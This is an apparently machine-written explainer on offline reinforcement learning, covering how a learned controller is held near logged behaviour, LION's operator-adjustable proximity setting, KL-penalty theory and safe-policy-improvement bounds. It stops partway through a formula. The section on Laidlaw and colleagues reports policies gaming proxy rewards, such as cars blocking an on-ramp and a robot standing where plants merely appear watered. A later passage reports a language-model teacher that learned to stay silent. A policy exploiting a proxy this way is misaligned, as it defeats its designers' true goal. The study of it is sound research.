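# Letting an operator choose at runtime how closely a learned controller follows logged behaviour

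## Learning a controller from logs, and the parameter that is hard to choose in advance

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning a controller from logged data. A plant, vehicle or robot has run for months or years under an earlier controller or human operators, and its sensors have logged what happened. A learning algorithm uses this log to produce a new controller meant to do the job better, without trials on the real machine. This is useful in industry because accurate simulators of physical equipment often do not exist, and experiments on the equipment cost money and can damage it.

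Nearly every method for learning a controller from logs has a parameter that fixes how closely the new controller must follow the logged behaviour. The new controller merely repeats that behaviour if the limit is too tight, and strays into actions nobody has tried if it is too loose. The right value is hard to know before the controller runs. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed letting a human operator set the parameter, and change it, during operation.

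### The turbine and its operator

*Policy Regularization for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, 2023) explains the subject with a hypothetical wind turbine operator who wants to generate more electricity. Swazinna's experiments all ran in simulation on other systems, but the turbine example is useful for defining the terms.

At each time step the turbine is in some *state*: the sensor readings for power output, rotational speed, torque, blade position, wind, turbulence and vibration. An *action* is a change to the power generated or to the orientation and angle of the blades. Each step earns a *reward*, here the electricity generated, perhaps minus a charge for wear. The operator's real interest is the *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole run, in which later rewards usually count for less:

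R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

An action can have a high immediate reward but lead to a low return, because some of its effects arrive later. For example, pitching the blades hard into a gust may raise output for a minute but shorten the life of a bearing.

A *policy* is a rule that turns the current state into an action. The *reference policy* is the behaviour that produced the log, such as that of an older control program or a rota of technicians. Papers also call it the behaviour, original or generating policy. A *value function*, written Q(s, a), is a learned estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *logged data* are a table in which every row holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

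The simplest use of such a table is *behaviour cloning*, in which a neural network learns to copy the logged actions, typically by minimising the squared difference between its own action and the recorded one. The resulting controller behaves in a way the operator already knows, but it doesn't produce any extra electricity. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to improve on the logged behaviour, but it learns by trying out actions on the turbine. Swazinna points out that the operator would lose money immediately if the turbine delivered only 75% of its normal output during early learning, and that some exploratory actions could increase vibration or rotational speed until parts broke. Learning from the log alone avoids both risks.

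### Why plain learning from the log fails

One might expect to feed the log to a standard algorithm and let it find the best policy. The trouble starts with how such an algorithm learns its value function. For each row of the log it pulls Q(s, a) towards a target:

r + γQ(s′, a′).

The log supplies the reward r and the next state s′, but a′ is the action the *new* policy would take in s′, and the log may contain no example of it. In that case, Q(s′, a′) is a neural network's extrapolation beyond its training data.

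Suppose the technicians always eased the blades out of strong gusts. The log then has no examples of holding the blades in during one, so the network's estimates of the value of holding will be too low for some gusts and too high for others. The algorithm next adjusts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated value, which favours the overestimates. These overestimates then enter the targets for earlier states, and the error spreads backwards through the whole value function. If the learner had access to the turbine, it would hold the blades in, receive a poor reward and correct its estimate. With only the log, it cannot make this correction, and the operator discovers the mistake after deployment. Researchers call the bad estimate *extrapolation error*. *Distribution shift* is the wider condition in which a policy meets states or actions that are rare or absent in the logged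 data. Some shift is unavoidable, since the purpose is to learn a policy that acts differently from the old one.

Swazinna recounts an experiment by Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup that isolates the effect. They trained a controller in a simulated environment with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a widely used algorithm that learns from a stored buffer of past experience. They then gave a second DDPG learner the same stored experience but no access to the environment, and the second learner performed far worse than the first.

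Swazinna's own comparison measures the damage on the industrial benchmark, a simulated system with the delays, noise and hidden variables common in industrial plants. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Each score is the tenth percentile of results over five training runs, a pessimistic measure. On five logs from a mediocre reference policy, with between 0% and 80% random actions mixed in, DDPG scored about −960 every time, while nine methods designed for logged data scored between −63 and −327. On a sixth log, made up entirely of random actions, DDPG improved to −178. This fits the explanation, because random actions cover the possibilities far more evenly than ordinary operation does.

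Some methods avoid the value function by training a *transition model*, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and trying out policies in it. The problem remains, because the model must also extrapolate to actions missing from the logs. Swazinna found that a naive version of this approach performed worse than the reference policy on logs with little variety.

### How each method holds the policy near the data

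The common remedy is to keep the policy away from areas where the estimates are unreliable. The table lists nine methods from 2018 to 2021 that Swazinna compares, each with its main parameter in its own notation. BRAC uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

| Method | Parameter | What it penalises or limits | A larger value keeps the policy |
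|---|---|---|---|
| BRAC (Behavior Regularized Actor Critic) | α | Penalises the KL divergence between the new policy and a model of the reference policy | closer |
| BEAR (Bootstrapping Error Accumulation Reduction) | λ | Penalises the same gap, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between distributions | closer |
| BCQ (Batch Constrained Q-Learning) | Φ | Limits how far the policy may shift an action drawn from a model of the reference policy | less close |
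| TD3+BC (a standard algorithm plus behaviour cloning) | λ | Weighs estimated value against the squared difference from the logged action | less close |
| CQL (Conservative Q-Learning) | α | Lowers the estimated value of proposed actions that differ from those in the log | closer |
| MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization) | λ | Reduces the predicted reward where the transition model is uncertain | closer |
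| MOReL (Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning) | ε | Ends a simulated run once transition models disagree by more than ε | less close |
| MOOSE (Model-based Offline Policy Search with Ensembles) | λ | Weighs estimated return against a penalty for actions that a network trained on the log reconstructs badly | less close |
| WSBC (Weight Space Behavior Constraining) | d | Limits the distance between the policy network's weights and those of a network that imitates the reference policy | less close |

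A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the log in MOPO but lets it move further away in MOOSE. The two parameters also have no common unit, so a value that worked in one method doesn't help in choosing a value for another. To keep the direction consistent, λ from here on means the *proximity setting*, where 0 is imitation of the reference policy and 1 is free optimisation of the estimated return.

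Swazinna groups all nine parameters under proximity, but they don't all limit the same thing. MOPO and MOReL penalise uncertainty in a model, whereas BRAC and TD3+BC penalise actions that differ from the logged behaviour. If the log contains many random actions, a transition model may have low uncertainty about a manoeuvre that the technicians would never have chosen deliberately, and MOPO would not discourage it. The two kinds of parameter are therefore not interchangeable for an operator who wants the turbine to behave in a recognisable way.

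Recent methods use more expressive policies but still have this parameter. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, use a flow model, a network that turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps and can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. They train one flow model purely to imitate the log, then train a one-step policy to maximise estimated value minus α times the squared distance between its action and the imitator's. They describe α as the method's only major hyperparameter (a number the designer sets rather than one learned in training). Doo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Flow*, guide the flow's intermediate steps with a value estimate, and a coefficient again sets the weight given to value relative to imitation. According to *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), constraining the policy in this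 way is now the most widely adopted approach, and its success depends crucially on the scale of the constraint.

Some methods do without this weight. Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, train a generative model to imitate the logged actions and let the new policy choose only that model's input, so the output should remain the kind of action found in the data. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, train many models that agree on the log and differ beyond it, then look for a policy with memory that does well on average across them. Over 33 datasets, their method, NEUBAY, performed about as well as leading methods that penalise departure from the data, and it set new best results on seven. A closeness penalty is therefore the usual way to deal with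 extrapolation error, but not the only one. A method without the parameter also gives an operator no setting of this kind to adjust.

### Why the value is hard to find beforehand

In most of machine learning, a designer picks such a number by trying several values and keeping the best. Academic researchers in this field do the same, because their "real system" is a simulator. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) describes a coarse search over values from 1 to 1,000, followed by a finer one for each environment. The best value varied significantly between tasks, and the paper leaves automatic selection to future work. *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses task-specific coefficients for the established methods it compares against, including Flow Q-Learning. Published scores therefore often reflect how a method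 performs after someone has found a good value.

The turbine operator cannot search like this, because each candidate value would mean running another untested policy on the turbine. Im and colleagues similarly say that sweeps for robots are feasible in simulation but prohibitively expensive and risky on hardware. The operator also cannot borrow a value from a similar project, because the best weight depends on the scale of the reward, the diversity of the data and the capacity of the network. For example, if the operator starts counting electricity in units a tenth the size, every estimated value grows tenfold, and the same penalty weight restrains the policy only a tenth as much.

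An alternative is to use the log to judge the candidates as well, a task known as *offline policy evaluation*. An evaluator can train a fresh transition model, or a value function specifically for the candidate policy, and can reweight the logged data to reflect how often the candidate would visit each state and action. These methods all depend on the log covering what the candidate does. Where it doesn't, there are no rows to reweight and the fresh model has to extrapolate too. Holding back part of the log as a test set is of limited help, because it checks whether a model predicts well under the reference policy, while the operator needs to know how well it predicts under a different one. The estimate is thus least reliable for the candidates that depart furthest from the log, which are the ones in doubt.

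Swazinna and colleagues also argue, more generally, that anyone with a better way of estimating a policy's return than the one used in training should have trained with it. That goes a little too far. Training searches for a policy that the estimator rates highly, so it favours policies whose return the estimator overestimates. A separate evaluator only has to rank a few finished policies that were not optimised against it, so it can still be useful. It cannot supply missing data, though, and the argument is right on that point.

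*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) is a recent example of how people choose hyperparameters in practice. It concerns bus holding, in which a controller keeps buses waiting at stops so that they do not bunch together. The controller learns from historical trips on which nobody applied any such control. The researchers trained policies under a range of hyperparameter settings and scored each by its own value function's average estimate at the end of training. They then ran every policy through 100 simulated episodes to check whether the scores were useful. An operator without a simulator would have to rely on the value function's estimate of its own policy, which extrapolation error inflates.

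### What a wrong value costs

If the policy is given too much freedom to depart from the logged behaviour, it exploits flaws in the estimate of its return, and the turbine performs far worse than predicted. Keeping the policy too close to the logs breaks nothing but brings no meaningful gain, and Swazinna expects that such a project would be discontinued.

Swazinna's benchmark results, where each method ran with fixed settings, show how bad the first kind of failure can be. WSBC was the best method on 11 of the 16 industrial logs, but on one log from the mediocre reference policy, with 60% random actions, it scored −243, while the reference policy itself scored about −75. CQL was best on one log from a well-optimised reference policy, but it scored −327 on a log from a bad one, where MOOSE, MOPO and WSBC scored between −110 and −126. These figures compare whole methods, so they do not prove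 that another value of the parameter would have prevented either failure. They do show that a method that does well on most logs can still do badly on another, which matters to an operator with only one turbine.

A toy problem from Ni and colleagues shows how caution can lead to worse results. A gambler has two slot machines and a log that covers only one of them, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the learned policy always plays the known machine, even if the other pays far better. Without the penalty, their policy tries the unknown machine briefly and then settles on the better one. It loses a little when the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot when it is better. Trying unknown actions is riskier on a turbine, because a single bad action can break it.

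### Moving the choice to runtime

Swazinna and colleagues let the operator choose λ after training. Their algorithm, LION, uses many values of λ to train a *conditioned policy*, a single network that takes λ as an extra input. The operator starts with λ at 0, checks that the turbine behaves as it did under the old controller, and raises λ in small steps. If vibration increases or output drops, the operator can return to the last satisfactory value immediately, without retraining.

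Each increase in λ is still a trial on the real system, with the operator as evaluator. But the trials start from known behaviour, proceed gradually and stop when the operator wants them to. Turning λ back restores the earlier policy but does not undo physical damage, such as a cracked blade. The scheme therefore suits systems that show signs of trouble before they suffer harm, provided somebody is watching for those signs.

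The proposal serves three purposes, which Swazinna and colleagues present together and which call for different evidence.

One purpose of adjusting λ at runtime is to find a value that performs better. Nobody could tune λ in advance because the necessary measurements were missing, but running the controller on the real turbine provides them. For a given reward there is a best value, and the aim is to get near it without losing much performance along the way. This does not require a human, since a program that raised λ until the return fell would do as well, provided it could measure the return quickly enough. Swazinna and colleagues say, however, that they are not seeking a fully automated solution.

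An operator may dislike a policy that earns more because it feels unfamiliar, or because it runs the rotor at speeds that look risky and that the reward function does not account for. The best λ is then the one the operator is content with, which can be well below the value that maximises return. Success here depends on whether changing λ changes the things the operator cares about, rather than on a higher score. It may not change them, because λ only sets the balance between following the old behaviour and maximising estimated return.

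Swazinna and colleagues argue that automation should be a tool for domain experts and not make them obsolete, and they expect that the law may come to require this. An operator who never moves λ from its first value could still be in control if they can intervene effectively and in time, while one who moves it every hour without understanding the effect might not be. Whether the setting keeps operators in control depends on what they notice, how fast they react and what authority they have, which benchmark scores don't measure.

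## Theory: what is gained and risked by departing from logged behaviour

When the penalty for departing from the reference policy is a KL divergence, a short derivation gives the resulting policy exactly, and a small example shows how that policy can go wrong.

### The policy that a KL penalty produces

Take a single state of the turbine. Let β(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a there, π(a) the probability under the new policy, and Q(a) the estimated value. The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy is

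KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)).

It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on actions that β seldom takes. The designer wants the π that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − (1/w) KL(π‖β),

where w is the freedom allowed. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds a multiplier ν for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

Q(a) − (1/w)[log(π(a)/β(a)) + 1] + ν = 0.

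Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = β(a) exp(wQ(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of β(a) exp(wQ(a)) over all actions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same steps for language models. To put w on the scale of the proximity setting, give the estimated value the weight λ and the penalty the weight 1 − λ. Then w = λ/(1 − λ), which is 0 for imitation and grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

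The formula multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that depends only on the estimated values. An action that the reference policy never takes therefore stays at probability zero, however high its estimated value. But an action that it takes very rarely can become likely if its value is overestimated by enough.

### A worked example with three actions

Suppose that in some state the technicians leave the blades alone 78% of the time, trim them slightly 20% of the time and pitch them hard 2% of the time. The network estimates the values of these actions as 0, 1 and 2, but the true values are 0, 1 and −2. It badly overestimates the value of hard pitching because the log has few examples of it.

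| w | λ | Leave alone | Trim | Pitch hard | Estimated return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.09 | −0.21 |

Raising w slightly improves the true return, because most of the probability that moves goes to trimming, which is actually better than leaving the blades alone. But each unit of w multiplies the odds of trimming over leaving the blades alone by about 2.7, and the odds of pitching hard over leaving them alone by about 7.4. Pitching hard, the overrated action, is too rare to matter at first but comes to dominate as w grows. The true return peaks near w = 0.6 and drops below that of the reference policy just after w = 1.

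This turning point can't be seen in the estimated return, which never falls as w increases. Its rate of change is the variance of the estimated values under the current policy, and a variance can't be negative. The true return changes at a rate equal to the *covariance* between estimated and true values. This is positive while the highly rated actions are mostly good ones, and turns negative once the policy takes the overrated action often enough. If every estimate were correct, the true return would keep rising with w. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of that result.

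An operator who measures the real return can find the turning point, but will detect harm much sooner than benefit. The best setting gains only 0.03 per decision, while the outcomes of single decisions vary by 0.5 or more. If decisions are independent, the operator needs about 3,000 at each of the two settings before the gain is twice its standard error. The loss at w = 2 reaches that threshold after about 60 decisions at each setting.

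The choice of distance measure also matters. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The policy at w = 0.5 is 0.11 from the reference policy by this measure. If the designer had limited total variation to 0.11 and used no KL penalty, the best-scoring policy would have moved the full 0.11 of probability to hard pitching, and the true return would have fallen to −0.06. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under such a limit only the actions with the highest estimated value gain probability, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

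### One-step gain against a penalty for deviation

The example ends after one decision. On a running turbine, each action also changes the states that come later. A standard bound deals with this by setting the gain from better actions against a penalty for deviation. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, state it for a policy that nobody may modify after training, which serves as their reference policy:

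J(π) − J(β) ≥ [1/(1−γ)] E[Ā(s)] − [2γ/(1−γ)²] ε δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- J is the return of a policy.
- Ā(s) is the average *advantage* of the new policy's actions in state s. An action's advantage is the extra return from taking it once and following the reference policy afterwards, compared with following the reference policy throughout.
- E is an average over the states that the reference policy visits, with later ones counting for less.
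- ε is the largest size of Ā(s) in any state.
- δ is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state.

The gain is averaged over the states visited under the logged behaviour, as if the turbine would keep visiting them in the same proportions. The penalty allows for those proportions possibly changing under the new controller.

With γ = 0.99, the gain is multiplied by 100 and the penalty by 19,800. Even if the new policy had the largest advantage ε in every state, the bound would guarantee an improvement only for δ below about 0.005, which means shifting at most half a percentage point of probability in any state. Hossain and colleagues measured a δ close to 1 in their experiments. With δ = 1 and ε = 1, the bound allows a loss of 19,700. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100, so the bound rules out no possible outcome. Hossain and colleagues use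 it only as a qualitative description of the trade-off. The bound also assumes the true advantages are known, but an operator has only estimates, so errors like the one in the three-action example add further risk.

### How small differences add up over a long run

The penalty is so large because it contains the square of 1/(1−γ). Here 1/(1−γ) is 100, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. A different action at any of those steps can alter the state, and the altered state can affect every later step.

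*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example, adapted here to the turbine, in which a small change in actions greatly changes how often each state occurs. Suppose a rotor is either healthy or permanently damaged, and only one action causes the damage. The reference policy takes this action on 1% of steps and the new policy on 2%. The two policies are almost indistinguishable in any single state, with a total variation of 0.01 and a KL divergence of about 0.004. But over a long run with γ = 0.99 and a rotor that nearly always starts healthy, the rotor is healthy for half of the discounted time under the reference policy and only a third under the new one. If the run is long enough, an arbitrarily small difference in actions can cause almost the same loss of healthy time.

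This construction proves that penalising differences between actions cannot guarantee an improvement in general. For nearly any such penalty, there is a problem in which some policy raises the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is a worst-case result. In many plants, low-level controllers return temperature, pressure or speed to a set point, so the effects of a small deviation die out. The danger is greatest in systems with states that are hard to leave.

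### Measuring distance by the states visited

The alternative is to compare where the policies go. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues study rewards that are wrong because a designer chose a convenient stand-in, or *proxy*, for the true goal. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r over the situations that the reference policy visits, and prove that

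(gain in true return)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return)/σ′ − √((1−r²)χ²)].

Here σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, and returns are per-step averages. χ² is a distance between the two occupancy measures, and it grows very quickly when the new policy visits situations that were rare under the reference policy.

The three-action example has only one step, so the theorem applies to it directly, with the estimated value as the proxy and a correlation r of 0.34. At w = 0.5 the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.022, and the actual gain is 0.030. At w = 1 the guaranteed gain is 0.008 and the actual gain is 0.009. At w = 2 the theorem no longer guarantees a gain, and the actual result is a loss. These guarantees are far more informative than a bound with a factor of 19,800, but calculating them requires r, which depends on the true value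 of actions that the log hardly contains.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings:

- **Traffic:** controlled cars merge onto a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes, so a car can score well by blocking the on-ramp.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits some political costs.
- **Glucose:** the policy doses insulin for a simulated patient, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health.
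- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a small grid and can stand in a spot where all of them appear watered.
- **Chatbot:** a language model learns from a reward model. Each response counts as one action, so the two ways of measuring distance coincide.

They trained policies on the proxy with penalties of various kinds and strengths, five runs for each. For the state-based penalties, they estimated the distance by training a second network to tell the two policies' situations apart. The table shows the median true reward for each kind of penalty at its best strength.

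| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | Action-based penalty | State-based penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both types of penalty prevented disaster. In the pandemic and glucose settings, however, the action-based penalty only about matched the reference policy, while the state-based penalty improved on it, by a third for glucose.

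The table shows results at the strength with the best true reward, but nobody knows that strength beforehand, so the results at other strengths are more relevant to an operator. In traffic, weakening one action-based penalty from 0.0001 to 0.00004 lowered the score from −1,290 to −50,840, about 22 times worse than the reference policy. In glucose, the score fell gradually, from −84,000 to −155,000, −270,000 and −460,000, as an action-based penalty was reduced from 0.015 to 0.006, 0.003 and 0.0015. An operator who raises λ in small steps would get a warning in glucose but might get none in traffic. Each score comes from a separately trained policy, so a single conditioned policy could change more smoothly.

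All of this training took place in simulators, where researchers could run the new policy and observe which states it visited. With only a log, a designer has to predict those states with a transition model, which again requires extrapolation. Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance to offline reinforcement learning superficial, because the difficulty in offline reinforcement learning is missing data rather than a wrong reward. After deployment, though, the turbine's sensors record the states it reaches at each new value of λ, and the operator can compare them with the log before changing λ further.

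### A guarantee based on how much evidence the log holds

A single w loosens the policy on every action, however few examples of it the log contains. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead sets the constraint separately for each action in each state. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must copy the reference policy's probability for that action. Otherwise, the new policy is free to optimise it.

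Suppose N is 10 and the log has 100 visits to the state in the three-action example, split 78, 20 and 2 among the actions. Hard pitching keeps its probability of 0.02, and the other 0.98 goes to trimming. The true return is 0.94, compared with at most 0.19 for any value of w. The method does so well because the action with the unreliable estimate also has little data.

SPIBB comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ (here the accepted chance of failure), the new policy's true return is no more than ζ below that of the reference policy, where

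ζ = [4V/(1−γ)] × √((2/N) log(2·S·A·2^S/δ)) − (estimated improvement).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible size of the return. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a log that the reference policy produced, and exact knowledge of that policy's probabilities.

The guarantee is very weak at realistic thresholds. One test problem is a 25-cell grid with four actions and γ = 0.95, where the reference policy scores 0.4 and the best possible policy scores 0.6. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the score drops by no more than 0.1, the formula requires about 33 million examples of an action in a state before the policy may depart from the reference policy on that action. In practice, a threshold of 20 was enough. Laroche and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 randomly generated logs. Even in the worst 1% of results, SPIBB remained safe,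 while unrestricted learning sometimes failed badly even on large logs.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduced the gap by proving a tighter guarantee for the same algorithm. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of states, rather than roughly in proportion to that number as in the original guarantee. But *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022, including one of LION's developers) tested the bounds of several provably safe methods and concluded that they need huge amounts of data to be useful.

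Scholl and colleagues also found an error in a variant that is closer to a continuous setting. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) lets the policy change every action a little, by an amount that depends on how uncertain its estimate is. Its safety proof assumes that estimates for the next state are never much more uncertain than those for the current one. This can fail when a state leads with equal chance to n others, because each of them has about 1/n of the data and its estimates are about √n times as uncertain. With γ = 0.99, two successor states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method and proved the new version safe.

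The assumption of a finite list of states is the main obstacle for a real turbine, because the same combination of sensor readings practically never occurs twice. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a score for how many similar situations the log contains. With a threshold of at least 8 on this score, the learned policy beat the reference policy even in the worst 10% of 300 runs, while a standard deep learning method did much worse than the reference policy. The proof doesn't cover this version, but the experiment suggests a useful design for an operator's setting, in which λ would apply only to actions with enough similar examples in the log.

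### When the reference policy is itself a learned copy

SPIBB needs the probabilities with which the technicians chose their actions, but a log contains only the choices. Designers therefore usually train an imitator and keep the new policy close to it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that, in finite problems, SPIBB still has a safety bound when the reference policy is estimated. Cohen and colleagues argue that in richer settings, staying close to an imitator can be poor protection.

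A policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the technicians. Suppose that technicians never pitch the blades hard in a storm, but the log can't establish this with certainty, so the imitator gives the action a probability of 0.005. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the technicians, because it sometimes does what they never do. Training the imitator on the log doesn't prevent this, because it reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(technicians‖imitator), which mainly ensures that the imitator gives some probability to everything the technicians do.

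The paper's main theorem concerns unprecedented situations. It considers an idealised imitator that gives some weight to every computer program consistent with the log, and more weight to shorter ones. One such program behaves like the technicians until some new event occurs, then maximises reward. No data from before the event can distinguish it from a program that always behaves like the technicians. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the program is only slightly longer, so the imitator still gives it meaningful weight. A new policy can then switch to maximising reward after the event, with a total KL divergence from the imitator limited by that extra length. This limit does not depend directly on the size of the log. More data does make the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, but extremely slowly.

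They tested parts of this with Mixtral, a language model, as the imitator. A second policy played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Its total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per episode (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led to empty replies from the student and a safe, neutral score. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original model's transcripts in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and in 85% with the 10-nat policy. Most of the divergence came early in the episode, because Mixtral predicts each word from the conversation so far. After a few silences it assigns a high probability to more silence, so staying silent adds almost no further divergence.

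How much of this applies to a turbine depends on the controller and the log. An imitator whose only input is the current state doesn't update on the policy's earlier departures, so the penalty applies again at every step. Dense data also helps. If the log has 10,000 visits to similar conditions and no hard pitching in any of them, a well-calibrated imitator should give hard pitching a probability below about 0.0003. Always pitching hard would then incur a penalty of at least 8 nats per step, compared with the 20 that Cohen and colleagues allowed for an entire conversation. Their theorem also concerns a planner that can find near-optimal strategies in new situations, which most industrial controllers are far from being able to do.

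This protection is incomplete. Designers often include recent readings and actions in the state because some important variables are hidden. The imitator can then again treat the policy's own departures as evidence of what comes next. A normal distribution fitted to past blade movements also gives some probability to movements that nobody ever made, however many rows the log has. And a log with plenty of data from ordinary weather may have none from a record storm or a failed sensor. In those conditions, λ = 0 produces the imitator's extrapolation, which may differ from what the technicians would do. Operators would most want to turn the setting back in these situations, but that is also where doing so is least reliable. If the old controller is a program that still runs, the designer can avoid this problem by using that program at λ = 0.

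Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers all the models that remain plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks for human help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a controller that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the people it learned from. Nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse approximating it with several networks where failure could be catastrophic.

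### What a poor or mixed reference policy does to a guarantee

All these guarantees compare the new policy with the reference policy, so they are of little use if the reference policy is poor. Hossain and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The cloned policy never reached the goal, and neither did any combination of it with a policy trained for the new objective. These combinations included the product of the two policies, which for Gaussian policies gives the same action as a KL penalty.

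Laroche and colleagues varied the quality of the reference policy in randomly generated problems with 50 states. When the reference policy was poor, unrestricted learning did better than SPIBB on small logs, on average and in safety, because almost any change was an improvement. When it was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Staying close to logged behaviour is therefore most valuable where that behaviour is already good and there is little left to gain. An operator whose turbine has been run badly has more reason to raise λ, provided the log contains examples of better operation.

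A log from several people raises a further problem. Suppose that in the same wind, half of the technicians turn the blades five degrees one way and half turn them five degrees the other way. An imitator trained on squared error learns to leave the blades where they are, which none of the technicians did, and a penalty on the squared distance then pulls the new policy towards that action. An imitator that represents both habits avoids this and lets the new policy adopt the better one with only a small penalty, since following one of two equally common habits diverges from the imitator by log 2, or about 0.7 nats, per step. But if the imitator chooses between the habits independently at every step, it can switch halfway through a manoeuvre and produce a sequence that no technician would have carried out.

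Mixed logs also lower the standard that a guarantee sets. If the day crew earns a return of 100 and the night crew 60, and each supplied half of the log, the reference policy has a return of about 80. A method guaranteed to earn at least the reference policy's return minus ζ could replace the day crew's way of running the turbine with one that earns 80 and still meet the guarantee.

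## Simulation experiments: one controller trained on every proximity setting

Each guarantee above covers one policy, computed for a single limit or penalty weight. An operator who turns λ up and down needs a policy for every value, and neighbouring values should produce similar behaviour. LION (Learning in Interactive Offline eNvironments), an algorithm by Swazinna and colleagues, trains one network to do this. In simulation, the network's return usually rose to a single peak as λ increased and then fell.

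### How LION trains its policy

LION first trains an *imitation model*, by behaviour cloning, and four transition models on the log. On the industrial benchmark, each transition model reads the last 30 steps, because some variables are hidden and some effects arrive late, and learns to predict the next 50. The designer can check both kinds of network on logged data held back from training. They then stay fixed while the policy trains by repeating these steps:

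1. Draw a starting state from the log and a value of λ between 0 and 1.
2. Feed the state and λ to the policy to get an action.
3. Compute the penalty p, the squared difference between this action and the imitation model's action.
4. Predict the reward with each of the four transition models. Keep the lowest prediction, e, and the next state from the same model.
5. Continue from that state with the same λ until the simulated run is 100 steps long.
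6. Adjust the policy's weights to increase the sum over the run of γᵗ[λe − (1 − λ)p].

The objective includes only the penalty at λ = 0 and only the predicted reward at λ = 1. Some caution remains even at λ = 1, because e is high only when all four models predict a high reward. Each action component ranges from −1 to 1, so its penalty lies between 0 and 4. LION rescales the rewards to a similar size.

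LION has no value function, so the policy is the only network that changes during these steps. The drawback is that training ignores everything after the hundredth step. This matters little on the industrial benchmark, where γ = 0.97 reduces a reward's weight to about 5% by then. Each transition model took about two hours to train on an ordinary processor, and the policy took 45 minutes.

The policy also depends on how often each value of λ is used in training. Swazinna and colleagues draw λ from Beta(0.1, 0.1), which strongly favours values near 0 and 1. About 64% of draws fall within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and only 19% fall between 0.1 and 0.9. When they drew λ uniformly, the policies at λ = 0 and λ = 1 behaved more alike, and on one log the policy at λ = 0 no longer reproduced the reference policy's return. Swazinna suspects that training on many middling values biases the network towards them.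 Greatly enlarging the network did not remove the effect.

Even with this distribution, the policy at λ = 0 did not copy the logged behaviour accurately enough. The penalty p compares the policy with the imitation model only in states that the simulated runs reach, and some of these never occurred on the plant. The policy can agree with the imitation model there and still depart from what the log contains. LION therefore adds a second penalty that uses the logged states and actions directly:

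η Σ [a − π(s, λ = 0)]².

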